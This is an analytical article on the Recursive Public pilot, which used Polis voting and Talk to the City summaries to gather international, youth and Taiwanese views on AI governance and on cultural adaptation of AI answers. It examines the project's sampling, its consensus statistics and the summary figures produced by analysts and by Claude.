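# Recursive Public: the vTaiwan and Chatham House experiment in public input on AI

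## What was the Recursive Public project and what did it set out to test?

Recursive Public was a 2023 pilot project that asked people in many countries what AI governance should address first, and whether an AI system should give different answers in different cultures. Three organisations ran it: Chatham House, a policy institute in London; vTaiwan, a Taiwanese civic community that has run open consultations on laws and regulations since 2014; and the AI Objectives Institute, a research organisation with people in the United States and Britain. OpenAI funded it with a $100,000 grant. The team recruited around a thousand people into international, international youth and Taiwan cohorts. Participants used Polis, an online tool, to vote on one another's short statements, and the team used language models to help summarise the results.

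*Recursive Public*, the team's final report (Devine, Krasodomski-Jones and colleagues, 2023), describes the project's main aim as testing "recursion", the idea that the outputs of one deliberation, and the decisions that follow from it, should feed into later ones, across several communities and over time. An ordinary public consultation closes on a fixed date and hands its results to whoever commissioned it. The team wanted to know whether a consultation on AI could continue instead.

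### The grant and the team

On 25 May 2023, OpenAI announced in *Democratic inputs to AI* (2023) that its nonprofit arm would award ten grants of $100,000 each for experiments in democratic ways of deciding what rules AI systems should follow, within the limits of the law. Each team had to build a prototype, involve at least 500 participants and publish its findings by 20 October. OpenAI did not intend the results to be binding, at least for the time being, and told applicants that progress on the process mattered more than the specific answers. According to OpenAI's *Democratic inputs to AI grant program* (2024), the company received nearly 1,000 applications from 113 countries, and a committee of employees and outside experts chose the ten winners.

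Applicants could write their own question or pick from a list of eight about how a model should behave, such as whether an assistant should give medical advice or offer emotional support. The Recursive Public team picked the question of what principles should guide AI on topics where human rights meet local cultural or legal differences, such as LGBTQ rights and women's rights. The question also covered whether an AI's answers should change with the place or culture in which people use it.

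OpenAI (2023) listed five team members. Alex Krasodomski-Jones worked on digital governance at Chatham House and had led the design of the Collective Intelligence Network, a deliberation project inside the British government. Carl Miller, a writer and journalist, had co-founded the Centre for the Analysis of Social Media at Demos, a British think tank. Flynn Devine had a background in citizens' assemblies, in which a selected group of residents studies a question and makes recommendations. Devine had helped found the Global Assembly, an international version that presented its declaration to the COP26 climate conference. Shu Yang Lin was an early vTaiwan contributor and had co-founded the Public Digital Innovation Space, an office within Taiwan's government. Jia-Wei "Peter" Cui contributed to vTaiwan and to g0v (pronounced "gov zero"), the network of civic programmers from which vTaiwan grew.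 The final report also lists Bruno Marnette and Rowan Wilkinson as authors, without giving their affiliations. The team members planned to spend between a fifth and half of their working hours on the project.

Several of these people had a stake in the method they were testing. Lin had helped to build it, and Miller had already introduced it to foreign readers in an admiring article, *Taiwan Is Crowdsourcing an Everybody-Wins Democracy* (Miller, 2020). They brought experience that a new team would have lacked, but the project's report is their account of their own work, and outsiders did not evaluate it.

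### How vTaiwan usually works

vTaiwan began in the aftermath of the Sunflower Movement of 2014, when protesters angry about secretive trade dealings with China occupied Taiwan's parliament. As PDIS's *A Strong Democracy Is a Digital Democracy* tells it, the minister Jaclyn Tsai went to a g0v hackathon that December and proposed a neutral platform on which online communities could exchange policy ideas. Volunteers from g0v built one with the government. Its process has four stages: proposal, opinion, reflection and legislation.

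The best-known case is Uber, whose drivers were carrying passengers in private cars without the licences that Taiwan required of taxi drivers. Shareable's *Open-data Hactivists Help Taipei Craft Regulatory Response to Uber* recounts it. In the summer of 2015 the organisers opened a four-week survey on Polis, and some 3,000 people took part. The points they agreed on set the agenda for a live-streamed meeting on 27 August with Uber, the relevant ministries, Taipei's largest taxi company and a taxi drivers' association. Uber agreed to encourage its drivers to get professional licences and register as taxi operators. Taiwan Taxi promised better service in return for demand-based pricing. In May 2016 the government agreed to ratify the points of consensus. Taxis would no longer have to be yellow, and high-end app-based operators could work legally as long as they did not undercut existing fares.

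Devine and colleagues call the principle "voices in the room". A vTaiwan consultation gets its legitimacy from including the parties that a decision will affect. The participants are not meant to be a statistical sample of the population. In the Uber consultation, the affected parties were Uber drivers, taxi drivers, riders and policymakers.

The agreement did not settle the dispute. By 2016 the authorities were already fining more Uber drivers, and in 2019 the transport ministry amended its rules so that rental-vehicle services had to charge by the hour or day and send each car back to the garage between trips. About 5,000 Uber drivers protested in Taipei, the Taipei Times (2019) reported. (Cui, in the Friedrich Naumann Foundation's *How Public Participation Can Improve AI Governance*, dates the vTaiwan deliberation itself to 2019, which is four years too late.)

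Officials agreed either to act on each point of consensus from a consultation or to explain why doing so was not yet feasible, according to High Impact Community Building (2016), a blog that reposted an early description of the process. PDIS says the government had no obligation to follow the recommendations, which can also be true because officials could explain instead of acting. Beth Noveck, the director of New York University's Governance Lab, told Horton (2018), in *The simple but ingenious system Taiwan uses to crowdsource its laws*, that most participation projects fail to win credibility with citizens because governments don't have to act on them, but she thought vTaiwan "far more institutionalized" than the others. By the community's own count, in vTaiwan's *Where do we go as a society?* (2023), more than 28 cases have gone through the process and 80% led to some decisive government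 action.

Most of that record predates the AI project by several years. Cui writes that after 2019 members drifted away, the government turned to other channels for public participation, the pandemic came, and activity stopped. Volunteers relaunched vTaiwan in 2023. In notes from a planning meeting that June, contributors recorded that no engineer was regularly maintaining the system and that there was no money for one, though a grant might bring an engineer back (vTaiwan, 2023). So the partner that supplied the model was still rebuilding itself at the time, including its connection with the government.

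The same notes list reasons why AI would be a harder topic than Uber. The stakeholders were fairly clear with Uber, whereas AI could affect almost anyone. Several government agencies share responsibility for AI. For example, a system for medical research might concern the health ministry, the science council and whoever oversees personal data. People whom online consultations already miss would fall further behind as the tools became more complex.

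### A second Taiwanese consultation in the same year

Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs also consulted the public about AI in 2023, and the two efforts are easy to confuse. The ministry's "Alignment Assemblies" were part of a wider programme run by the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation that also partnered with OpenAI. According to Participedia's *When AI Meets Governance*, the ministry commissioned a centre at National Chengchi University to lead the Taiwanese assemblies. The ministry's *Democratizing AI Futures Deliberative Workshops* records that the centre drew on opinions from the ministry's own Polis site and held workshops in Taipei in August and Tainan in September. The assemblies considered how generative AI affects Taiwanese society in the areas of jobs, false information, education and data.

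The two efforts overlapped considerably. Both used Polis, and the AI Objectives Institute worked on both. The minister, Audrey Tang, had moderated the Uber meeting and co-founded the Public Digital Innovation Space with Lin. In an interview published by Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs, Tang also recalled a long conversation with Wojciech Zaremba of OpenAI that "did eventually lead to" the announcement of the grant programme. But a ministry commissioned the assemblies to inform its own domestic policy, while Recursive Public had no government backing and addressed its results primarily to a company. In their grant proposal, vTaiwan and Chatham House distinguished their project on this basis, presenting it as a test of what non-governmental and international deliberation could do.

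### What "recursive public" means

The name comes from *Two Bits* (Kelty, 2008), Christopher Kelty's study of free software, which anyone may copy and change. Kelty defines a recursive public as one "vitally concerned with the material and practical maintenance and modification" of the means by which it exists. For example, programmers argue about the Internet using mailing lists, software and standards that they themselves write and repair. Kelty calls such a public recursive because its members want to be able to change every layer their discussion depends on, from the medium to the software that runs it and the protocols and licences beneath that software. A recursive public is also independent of states, churches and corporations, though never completely, and it responds to them by building working alternatives as well as by voicing opinions.

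vTaiwan fits this description fairly well. Its volunteers write the code and adapt the open-source tools with which they consult. Hsiao, Lin and colleagues, in *vTaiwan*, a 2018 paper that Tang co-wrote, had already applied Kelty's term to the community's culture.

The grant proposal opens by quoting Kelty on collectives "capable of speaking to existing forms of power". An ellipsis replaces the words just before this, in which Kelty says that such a collective is independent of other forms of constituted power. The proposal later uses "recursive" in a new sense, to describe a process that continuously puts its outputs back into discussion, with "snapshots" of opinion along the way. The final report keeps that sense and extends it to include information passing between decision-makers, communities and deliberations.

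Kelty's recursion goes from a conversation down through the layers of technology and law beneath it, while the project's goes from one conversation to the next. By Kelty's definition, someone who votes on statements in a tool that others chose and set up is a member of an ordinary public. The vTaiwan volunteers come much closer to his original meaning than the thousand or so people they helped to recruit, and a project with OpenAI as its funder and main audience fell short of the independence Kelty describes. These differences are not an argument against linking deliberations, which should be judged on its own merits.

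### The four requirements

Devine and colleagues set out four requirements for more democratic governance of AI: recursion, multi-stakeholder participation, agenda-setting power and scalable technology.

They argue for recursion by criticising existing methods, which they call monolithic. A typical deliberation takes one issue to one group of participants, over one period, and produces one output, most often for a government decision. This suits a law, because Parliament needs advice on a particular bill at a particular time, and the text then changes little for a while. AI keeps changing after the consultation closes, so advice on last year's systems may miss what this year's can do. *Collective intelligence and AI governance* (Luciano, 2023) reports a talk in which Devine made the same argument, that participation has to "move at the same pace as technology and societal norms".

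Recursion in their account has four parts. "Dynamic issue surfacing" means adding new problems to the agenda as they arise. "Process chains" connect a series of deliberations so that very large numbers of people can contribute without all joining the same one. "Time-fluid conversations" reopen earlier conclusions that are out of date. "Multiple audiences and outputs" means presenting results in different forms for policymakers, engineers and users.

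The other three requirements are multi-stakeholder participation, agenda-setting power and scalable technology. Multi-stakeholder participation would bring in representative samples, officials, developers, civil society and the communities most affected, each by a suitable route. Agenda-setting power matters because these groups have different priorities, and whoever writes the question chooses among them. AI engineers may worry most about the safety of the most advanced models, defence officials about misuse by hostile actors, and campaigners about facial recognition. Scalable technology chiefly means using language models to condense one group's discussion into something another group can read and respond to. Without it, chains of deliberations on this scale would need a great many people to write summaries.

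The contrast with lawmaking may be less sharp than this suggests. The Uber rules needed revision within a few years, so a one-off consultation can become outdated in transport policy too. That strengthens the case for recursion, but makes AI seem less of a special case. OpenAI's review of the ten projects also gives recursion some support, because many teams found that opinions changed often, even from one day to the next. But some of that rapid change may be noise, which a process that feeds every result straight into the next round would carry forward.

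A more serious difficulty is that, if a conversation never closes, it is harder to say when anybody owes the participants an answer. In 2015 and 2016, by contrast, the government had to respond to a definite set of proposals. The applicants partly anticipated this problem, warning in their application that people might have less reason to take part without an outcome mandated by government.

### From proposal to pilot

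The original plan was narrower than the project the team ran. It would start with OpenAI's question about human rights and local culture and follow vTaiwan's usual process: a steering group, invitations to experts and stakeholders, learning materials, then an international discussion on Polis. The applicants scheduled two snapshots, for 6 October and 24 November 2023, and planned to share the results with participants so that they could revise their views. A second track would examine how AI might improve deliberation and end in a discussion paper and a public event around Britain's AI summit that autumn.

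The order had changed by the time recruitment opened, when vTaiwan and Chatham House told prospective members on their sign-up form that the project would start with an open deliberation, in English, on the issues that people around the world wanted on the agenda. TICTeC's *Learnings from Recursive Public* (2024), a conference listing for a talk by Lin, gives the wording: "What should be top of the agenda as humanity develops and deploys artificial intelligence?" The team put OpenAI's question to the youth and Taiwan cohorts in a later "deep dive", a follow-up deliberation on a single contested issue.

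This brought the pilot partly into line with its own principle that the public should have the power to set the agenda. In the report's outline of the method, contentious areas from the agenda-setting round move on to a deep dive. But the pilot's deep-dive question came almost word for word from the May 2023 list by OpenAI, its funder, and the applicants had chosen it before any participant voted. The international cohort could say what mattered to it, but it did not choose the subject that the others would examine more closely.

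The team still wanted to connect separate discussions after the plan changed. In OpenAI's *Democratic Inputs to AI* (2023), a recording of the grant winners' demonstrations that September, the team describes an infrastructure for comparing and linking processes held with different audiences, some online and others face to face.

Devine and colleagues acknowledge two large departures from vTaiwan's normal practice. Only the Taiwan cohort followed Polis with a face-to-face meeting, the stage at which Uber and the taxi companies made their concessions in 2015. Also, no parliament or ministry had a decision to make at the end of the process.

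## How were people recruited, and how did Polis and Talk to the City process their views?

Devine and colleagues divide the pilot into six steps:

1. The team recruited 528 people to the international cohort, 327 to the youth cohort and 212 to the Taiwan cohort.
2. Participants used Polis to propose and vote on priorities for AI governance.
3. Analysts and language models summarised those priorities.
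4. The team took a contentious question to a deep dive.
5. Analysts and language models summarised where participants agreed and where they divided.
6. The team compiled the outputs for OpenAI, the participants and the public.

The published agenda-setting results come from the international cohort. The youth cohort's deep dive lasted two days. About 40 people attended the face-to-face meeting in Taiwan, and another 36 added their opinions online afterward.

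### Recruitment

The team had no money for recruitment, so it relied on snowballing, in which people who hear about a project invite others. For the international cohort, it started with a website, social media posts, direct emails and its own professional contacts. Several newsletters, including those of the Democracy Network and Effective Altruism London, also carried the invitation. The youth cohort came from a global youth network based at Chatham House. In Taiwan, the team used existing networks and social media, and approached key stakeholders directly.

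The international cohort came from 52 countries, but 52% of its members were from the UK. If that percentage covers all 528 people, the other 51 countries averaged about five participants each. About 65% of the cohort were men, and 65% were aged 25 to 54. Academia and education accounted for 21%, technology for 15% and non-profit organisations for 10%. About 52% worked in or around AI, though most participants rated their experience with it about halfway between newcomer and expert. Devine and colleagues give no similar profile of the youth or Taiwan cohorts.

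The reliance on experienced participants was partly intentional. In their grant proposal, vTaiwan and Chatham House argued that new users often lack the skills to take part effectively in a short project. They preferred to start with people who already knew how deliberation worked and test later whether the process suited others.

The three cohorts total 1,067 people, consistent with the team's statement that it engaged over 1,000. Elsewhere in the same report, Devine and colleagues write that "700+" people took part in the digital consultations, and they do not explain the difference. Some recruits may have signed up and never voted. The deep-dive summary counts all 327 members of the youth cohort as participants, so those non-voters would have to come from the other two cohorts and could be as many as half of their 740 members. Either total meets OpenAI's minimum of 500.

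### What volunteers can show

People who choose to join a consultation cannot show what the general public wants, because joining takes time, interest and some confidence with the subject, which people have in unequal amounts. In a consultation on AI, the bias may also be towards optimism about the technology. OpenAI reported that some of the grant teams found the participants they recruited online to be more optimistic about AI, and that this optimism went with more support for how AI models behave. A cohort in which half the members work in or around AI might well have the same bias.

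Polis does not require volunteers. *Polis & the Political Process* (Smith, O'Brien and colleagues, 2020) describes how the think tank Demos ran it with a nationally representative sample of 997 people in the UK and weighted the responses by age, income, education, past vote and several other characteristics. Demos wanted to reflect the public at large "rather than a self-selecting sample", as quoted in the Computational Democracy Project's *DEMOS pairs Polis with nationwide representative sampling*. Some bias remained because younger people tended to join early in the week and so were less likely to vote on statements that arrived later. The Recursive Public applicants cited this work in their proposal and offered to try a different sample if OpenAI wanted one.

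Devine and colleagues reply that vTaiwan's principle of "voices in the room" does not call for a representative sample. But without one, the team cannot support its conclusion that "a significant proportion of the general public" wants to take part in AI governance. A thousand people volunteered, but that doesn't show what proportion of the public was willing, because nobody knows how many others saw the invitation and ignored it.

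The reply does establish that a consultation can be useful without a representative sample. A concern that only one participant raises may still deserve a developer's attention, and agreement between opposed parties is worth knowing about however they were recruited. But someone has to check that the right people took part, which is harder with AI than it was with Uber. The team's profile of the international cohort covers country, gender, age and work, but includes little about how AI affects the participants. The principle also doesn't make a figure such as "70% agreed" meaningful, because the figure might have been different if another newsletter had carried the invitation.

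### Voting on Polis

A Polis conversation opens with seed statements so that the first participants have something to vote on. The team wrote its seeds to represent a range of views. Participants see one statement at a time and choose agree, disagree or pass. They can submit their own statements of up to 140 characters, but they cannot reply to other people's. For the deep dive, the team also prepared a learning resource with help from experts.

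Moderators could reject statements that were harmful, irrelevant, aimed at particular people or likely to derail the conversation, and the team logged every decision. In *Polis*, a paper by the tool's developers, Small, Bjorkegren and colleagues (2021) warn that moderation can introduce bias and that the method depends on moderators who try to avoid it. A log allows someone else to check the moderators' decisions for bias. Devine and colleagues do not say how many statements their moderators rejected.

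Participants do not all vote on the same statements. The software picks the next one at random, but with a higher chance for statements that have a higher priority score:

priority = [P(agree) × (1 − P(pass)) × (1 + E) × (1 + 2^(3 − N/5))]²

P(agree) and P(pass) are the estimated shares of voters who agree and pass. E measures how well the statement separates people with different opinions, and N is the number of votes it has received. The last factor gives new statements more exposure. It is 9 for a statement with no votes, 3 after ten votes and close to 1 after several dozen. The first factor gives popular statements more exposure than unpopular ones, other things being equal.

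In *It Takes Three to Converse*, Gelauff (2026) studied the records of 119 Polis conversations, each with at least 100 participants. Participants had access to less than half of the statements, and they voted on more when the number remaining looked manageable. The agenda-setting round produced 389 statements, so most of its participants probably voted on a small share of them. Someone who voted on the first morning of the two-day youth deliberation would have missed all later statements unless they returned.

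Two features of Polis make it awkward for setting an agenda. Small and colleagues say it works less well for questions that ask people to rank or prioritise, and the team asked what should be at the "top of the agenda". A participant can agree with every proposed priority, which shows that the ideas are acceptable but not which should come first. People are also more likely to agree with a statement than to disagree with its opposite, as Smith and colleagues point out, so high agreement is partly a product of the format.

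### From votes to opinion groups

Polis stores votes in a matrix with a row for each participant and a column for each statement. An agree vote is 1, a disagree vote is −1 and a pass is 0. The software drops anyone who has voted on fewer than seven statements. By the developers' count, close to 2,000 people took part in the Uber consultation (Shareable's figure was 3,000), and 1,238 remained after this step.

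Most cells in the table are empty because most people have not seen most statements. Polis fills each gap with the average vote on that statement. It then applies principal component analysis, a standard technique that finds the directions in which the rows differ most, and keeps the first two. These become the axes of a map on which people who vote alike appear close together. Filling gaps with averages pulls people who have voted on few statements towards the centre, so Polis multiplies each person's distance from the centre by the square root of total statements divided by statements voted on. This doubles the distance for someone who has voted on a quarter of the statements.

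Finally, k-means clustering divides the people on the map into groups. It assigns each person to the nearest of k centres, moves each centre to the average position of its members, and repeats until little changes. Polis tries two to five groups and chooses the number for which people are most similar to their own group and most different from the others. It switches to a new number only after that number has scored best four times in a row.

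Each of these steps loses information. In the Uber consultation, the two axes captured about 28% of the variation in the votes, although the first separated Uber's supporters from its opponents clearly enough to be useful. *Computational Challenges in Scaling Democratic Deliberation* (2026) notes that principal component analysis was not designed for this kind of voting data, and that k-means can leave some people far from the centre of the group meant to represent them.

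The developers also chose the limit of five groups, so a report of two or three groups is not purely a finding about the public. Gelauff also found that nobody can reproduce the exported groups from the votes alone, because Polis starts each calculation from the previous one, which makes the result depend on the order of events. Gelauff recommends that organisers run their own analysis after voting closes.

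### Measuring agreement across groups

Polis uses the groups to look for bridging statements, the ones that people support across groups that otherwise disagree. Small and colleagues give a score for this, which *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) and others call group-informed consensus. For each group, take the number of agree votes plus one and divide it by the total number of votes, passes included, plus two. Then multiply the results for all the groups:

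score = product over groups of (agrees + 1) / (votes + 2)

Adding one to the number of agree votes and two to the total number of votes keeps a few votes from producing an extreme result. A group with no votes contributes ½, and a group in which two people voted and both agreed contributes ¾ instead of 1.

Suppose that a conversation has one group of 60 people and one of 20, and that everybody votes on two statements:

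| Statement | Agree, group of 60 | Agree, group of 20 | Overall agreement | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 57 | 4 | 76% | 58/62 × 5/22 = 0.21 |
| B | 42 | 14 | 70% | 43/62 × 15/22 = 0.47 |

Statement A is more popular only because of its strong support in the larger group. Four in five members of the smaller group did not agree with it. Statement B has the support of 70% of each group, and its score is more than twice Statement A's. Multiplication gives the groups equal weight whatever their size, so a large majority cannot make up for a small group's opposition.

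The report's headline counts use overall agreement. "Firm consensus" means at least 70% agreement and "super-consensus" at least 90%, so statement A would qualify as firm consensus. OpenAI described Recursive Public as one of the processes designed to find proposals with strong support across polarised groups, but counting statements above 70% overall does not measure support across groups.

How much this matters depends on how divided the participants were. Devine and colleagues say the open question in the agenda-setting round produced less distinct groups on the Polis map than a narrow one might have. Where groups barely differ, overall agreement and agreement within each group will be similar. The deep dive split its participants, so a percentage for the whole cohort could easily hide a one-sided vote. The bridging score also has weaknesses. It relies on the grouping, with all the problems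 above, and it falls as the number of groups rises. Support of 70% in every group gives a score of about 0.49 with two groups and 0.17 with five, so the score works best for comparing statements within one conversation.

### From groups of people to groups of ideas

The weak groups in the agenda-setting round were one reason why the team turned to Talk to the City, the AI Objectives Institute's open-source tool. Polis ignores what the statements mean. It would produce the same groups if every statement were in a language that its developers could not read, or even if participants were voting on pictures. Talk to the City works from the text:

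1. A language model extracts the main arguments and puts them into a consistent form.
2. The tool turns each argument into an embedding, a long list of numbers that represents its meaning, so that similar arguments have similar numbers.
3. Clustering algorithms group the arguments whose embeddings are close together, and the tool displays them on a two-dimensional map.
4. A language model writes a label and a summary for each cluster.

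Polis therefore groups people who vote alike, while Talk to the City groups similar ideas. Grouping ideas suited the open question of what should be on the agenda, because people with different politics often share broad priorities, and Polis can produce only a few groups however many topics come up. Devine and colleagues also hoped to bring out ideas that many people supported but nobody ranked first, and to reduce the risk of obscuring minority opinions.

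That last hope is doubtful, because the team first used the Polis votes to decide which statements would go on the map. A statement needed more than five votes, and at least 75% of them had to be the same, whether agree or disagree. This left 250 of the 389 statements. A view that divided participants could not appear, however many people held it. Grouping statements by meaning also doesn't show who supports them. Two statements on the same subject can appear side by side even if participants accepted one and rejected the other, as happened with proposals for international governance.

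Labelling was also difficult. Talk to the City proposed the labels "AI and Environmental Sustainability" and "AI in Environmental Sustainability and Conservation" for two clusters, which did not show how they differed. Analysts looked at the language that distinguished the clusters and found that one was mostly about the environmental costs of AI, such as its energy use, and the other about using AI to protect the environment. They renamed the clusters "Conservationism" and "Techno-environmentalism".

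In the Ministry of Digital Affairs' *Conversation with AI Objectives Institute*, Deger Turan of the institute showed the Recursive Public data to Taiwanese officials. He explained that a good label has to convey what is distinctive about a cluster as well as its theme, because every cluster in a consultation like this one is likely to be about AI.

### Who wrote the summaries

For the agenda-setting round, software extracted and grouped the arguments, but an analyst with experience of AI governance wrote the final description of each cluster. Devine and colleagues say that these descriptions are subjective and that another analyst might have written different ones.

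For the youth deep dive, analysts first summarised the Polis report themselves. The team then gave the data to Claude, Anthropic's language model, and asked it to group the statements by theme, assess how far people agreed and suggest ways forward. Devine and colleagues report "strong alignment" between the two summaries but give no numerical measure. People summarised the face-to-face meeting in Taiwan without AI.

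The team expected human summaries to remain essential in the near term, mainly because regulators did not yet trust those written by language models. It thought the models of 2023 could already write summaries as good as its analysts' or better. The episode with the environmental labels suggests that quality was also a problem, at least for that task. The team was also judging a tool that one of its members had helped to make. According to an early product page, the AI Objectives Institute's *Talk to the City*, Bruno Marnette, a co-author of the report, led the tool's development.

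### Talk to the City since the pilot

The AI Objectives Institute's *Process Card* (2024), updated that May, still described Talk to the City as an alpha, or early version under rapid revision. By then the tool could sort opinions into topics and subtopics, link each claim to quotations from participants and suggest reasons for disagreements. A report on about 100 paragraph-length responses usually cost less than $10.

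The institute had tested the tool on interviews with formerly incarcerated people in Michigan. Reviewers flagged 4.91% of 529 extracted claims, or about 26, as inaccurate, in the wrong category or fit for removal. After corrections, they removed 2.84% of the 529. Across the institute's reports so far, up to 10% of the extracted opinions were redundant or in the wrong place. These rates may not apply to Recursive Public, because a Polis statement is already a single short claim, so extraction errors are less likely. The institute also listed a representative sample as one of the conditions for the tool to work well, and Recursive Public's sample was not representative.

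The tool did not yet support recursion. Colleen McKenzie, one of its developers, said the year after the pilot that they had not yet built the "recursive loop" that the Recursive Public team had described. The institute listed the lack of feedback between participants as a limitation of the design.

By September 2025, people could use Talk to the City through a website, and its code was still open, according to the AI Objectives Institute's code page for the tool. Users supply a spreadsheet of comments, and the tool sorts the claims in them into topics and subtopics. There appears to be no published account of a new version or further evaluation in 2026.

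## What did participants agree on, where did they divide, and do the figures hold up?

In the international cohort's agenda-setting round, about four in five statements won at least 70% agreement. In the youth cohort's deep dive, only about one in 25 did. The Taiwan cohort came in between, although it discussed the same question as the youth cohort. Devine and colleagues give these totals:

| Cohort | Subject | Statements | Firm consensus (70% or more) | Super-consensus (90% or more) |
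|---|---|---|---|---|
| International | Priorities for AI governance | 389 | 307 (79%) | 171 (44%) |
| Youth | Human rights and local culture | 51 | 2 (4%) | 0 |
| Taiwan | Human rights and local culture | 75 | 43 (57%) | 2 (3%) |

### Priorities for AI governance

Talk to the City sorted the statements that drew more agreement from the international cohort into nine clusters. Participants were most united on three. The digital rights cluster covers personal data, transparency and accountability, issues campaigners had worked on long before ChatGPT. Participants wanted developers to ask permission before training models on people's data, and to pay for that data. In the cluster on AI and power, they worried that AI would concentrate power in companies or the state, and they wanted more kinds of people to have a say in regulation. In the conservationism cluster, they called for environmental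 risk assessments of AI and less electronic waste.

The report gives the votes for two statements from each of these clusters. The percentages here leave out people who passed:

| Cluster | Statement, in short | Agree | Disagree | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digital rights | Teach people about the benefits, limits and biases of generative AI | 77 | 3 | 96% |
| Digital rights | Use laws and regulation to make AI use transparent | 75 | 6 | 93% |
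| AI and power | Include civil society, academia, industry and open-source developers in global regulation | 83 | 4 | 95% |
| AI and power | Spend less time discussing how to moralise AI | 42 | 4 | 91% |
| Conservationism | Take account of AI's energy demands and infrastructure | 68 | 5 | 93% |
| Conservationism | AI could help make production or extraction of scarce resources more efficient | 47 | 5 | 90% |

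Most of these statements are easy to accept because participants didn't have to give anything up by agreeing. The statement about scarce resources is a prediction, so agreeing with it doesn't set a priority. The support for less moralising is also in some tension with another result from the digital rights cluster, that regulation should reflect a range of moral philosophies. Different people may have voted on the two ideas, or the same people may have accepted both without comparing them.

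Three of the nine clusters concern the environment. Participants raised AI's environmental harms, supported using AI against poaching and illegal logging, and wanted developers to respect animals and ecosystems as well as people. The environment was not necessarily their top concern, because the number of clusters depends on how many statements people wrote about a subject and how the software divided them. A few prolific participants could have had a large effect.

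Participants were less united on geopolitics, on democratisation and security, and on international governance, but they had a fairly clear view of international institutions. They rejected a world government, a global AI agency and any similar authority over AI development, but supported a permanent global forum on AI regulation. These positions are compatible because governments can discuss rules in a forum without giving up any power to it. Participants also rejected placing all AI development inside a single company or state body, an idea that came mainly from people thinking about artificial general intelligence (AI that could match humans at most intellectual work).

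Devine and colleagues call these three subjects "notably more divisive", but that is only relative to the rest of the map. Because the map had a 75% threshold, the statements that remained on international governance mostly showed agreement, including agreement that some proposals were bad. The map highlighted statements with at least ten votes and at least 90% on one side, and fewer statements on these subjects reached that level.

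In the demonstration that OpenAI recorded in September 2023, the team said that the more divisive statements were about pursuing superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, and focusing on existential risk, the danger that AI could destroy humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. The automatic transcript has errors, but this passage is clear enough. Neither subject has a cluster on the published map, probably because of the 75% rule, so a developer who read only the map would miss one of the cohort's main disagreements.

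### Could the agreement be due to chance?

A statement needed only six votes to go on the map. With six votes, at least five must be on the same side to reach 75%. If the population is evenly split and nobody passes, this happens by chance about 22% of the time (in 14 of the 64 possible vote sequences). If 60% of people support the statement, it happens about 27% of the time. A place on the map is therefore weak evidence of consensus when few people have voted.

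The stricter rule for highlighting is much better. With ten votes, it requires at least nine on one side, which an evenly split population would produce only about 2% of the time.

Chance cannot explain the overall result, though. Even if all 389 statements had received just six votes each from an evenly split population, about 85 would have qualified for the map, and 250 did. Nor can chance explain the six statements in the table above, which each had between 46 and 87 votes, with at least 90% in favour.

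The headline count of 307 statements is less reliable than these examples. Devine and colleagues state no minimum number of votes for it, and at least 57 of the 307 did not qualify for the map because they had 75% agreement or less, or no more than five votes. Even a large majority of those who voted on a statement is a small part of the cohort. The most popular example, on who should take part in global regulation, received 87 votes for or against from a cohort of 528.

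### The youth cohort and local culture

The team's analysts concluded that, in the deep dive on human rights and local culture, about half of the youth cohort generally favoured universal principles and about half favoured adapting AI to local culture or law.

Devine and colleagues quote four statements to illustrate this division:

| Statement, in short | Agree | Disagree | Larger side |
|---|---|---|---|
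| ChatGPT should follow a country's laws even if the country does not respect human rights | 74 | 195 | 72% disagree |
| In very religious countries, AI tools should reflect those traditions in their answers | 144 | 106 | 58% agree |
| ChatGPT should answer differently on women's rights in different countries | 55 | 207 | 79% disagree |
| AI should not make decisions where there is an ethical dilemma | 102 | 36 | 74% agree |

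Participants were closely divided only on the statement about religious countries. More than 70% rejected two of the others, and most agreed that AI should stay out of ethical dilemmas. Whether the youth cohort was "divided" depends partly on whether shared rejection counts as consensus. The team counted it on the agenda-setting map, which included statements that nearly everyone opposed. If the team had also counted it here, three of these four statements would have passed the 70% mark, more than the two the report finds in the whole deliberation.

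How the team counted passes might also explain the difference. The team didn't report whether its percentages include them. If eight people passed on the statement about ethical dilemmas and the team counted them as voters, agreement would fall just below 70%. The same ambiguity affects the other cohorts' totals.

The votes also suggest that some participants wanted a mix of universal and local principles, which dividing the cohort into two equal camps hides. A majority would let AI reflect religious traditions, but a larger majority opposed changing its answers on women's rights. If the same people voted on both statements, more than a third of them must have held both views. They may have been willing to let an AI adapt its tone or examples, as long as its answers on rights did not change.

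### Claude's figures

Claude sorted the youth cohort's statements into three themes. It put 25 under universal principles (281 agreeing, 86 disagreeing). Another 17 favoured adapting to local context (255 agreeing, 104 disagreeing), and 12 called for careful regulation without taking a side on the main question (186 agreeing, 13 disagreeing).

These totals cannot be sums of the votes. The statement about women's rights alone drew 207 disagree votes, while the three themes together have only 203. The themes contain 54 statements, the same number that received at least ten votes, so Claude does not seem to have left out the heavily opposed ones. The totals also cannot be counts of people for and against each theme, because universal principles would then have 367 people and local adaptation 359, but only 327 took part. The report does not explain how Claude arrived at the numbers. Most likely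 it made them up or added incorrectly, and nobody checked them against the Polis data.

Claude's conclusion does not follow from its own figures either. It wrote that universal principles had the most consensus, but by its totals, 77% agreed with that theme and 93% agreed with careful regulation.

A smaller discrepancy is in the number of statements, which the report gives as 51 in its summary and 59 in its account of the deep dive. This makes little difference to the result, since two statements with firm consensus would be 4% of 51 or 3% of 59.

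The report's claim of "strong alignment" between the human and AI summaries is loosely true, because both described opinions on universal and local principles as mixed. But that conclusion is easy to reach when the question offers those two options. Neither summary reflected how heavily participants had voted against giving up human rights to suit local law or custom. The agreement between the summaries therefore doesn't show that either is accurate, and each needs to be compared with the votes.

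Claude's suggestions were better than its arithmetic. It proposed basing AI's principles on international human rights law while using cultural expertise to apply them locally, and allowing customisation unless it conflicted with core values. These proposals fit the four quoted votes better than the analysts' description of an even split does.

### The Taiwan cohort online

vTaiwan's *9/24 逐字稿整理*, a transcript of the face-to-face meeting on 24 September 2023, gives more detail about the Taiwanese results. By that date 188 people had cast over 4,500 votes on 75 statements, 30 of which were the organisers' seeds. Each statement had about 60 votes on average, so small numbers are less of a problem here than on the agenda-setting map. Polis found three opinion groups.

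The five statements with the most support, which the organisers presented at the meeting, were fairly general. For example, participants wanted generative AI to be neutral, open and understandable, and did not want developers to train it on customers' data or invade people's privacy. In his article for the Friedrich Naumann Foundation, Cui also reports support for open-source AI and for greater cultural sensitivity at every stage from development to use.

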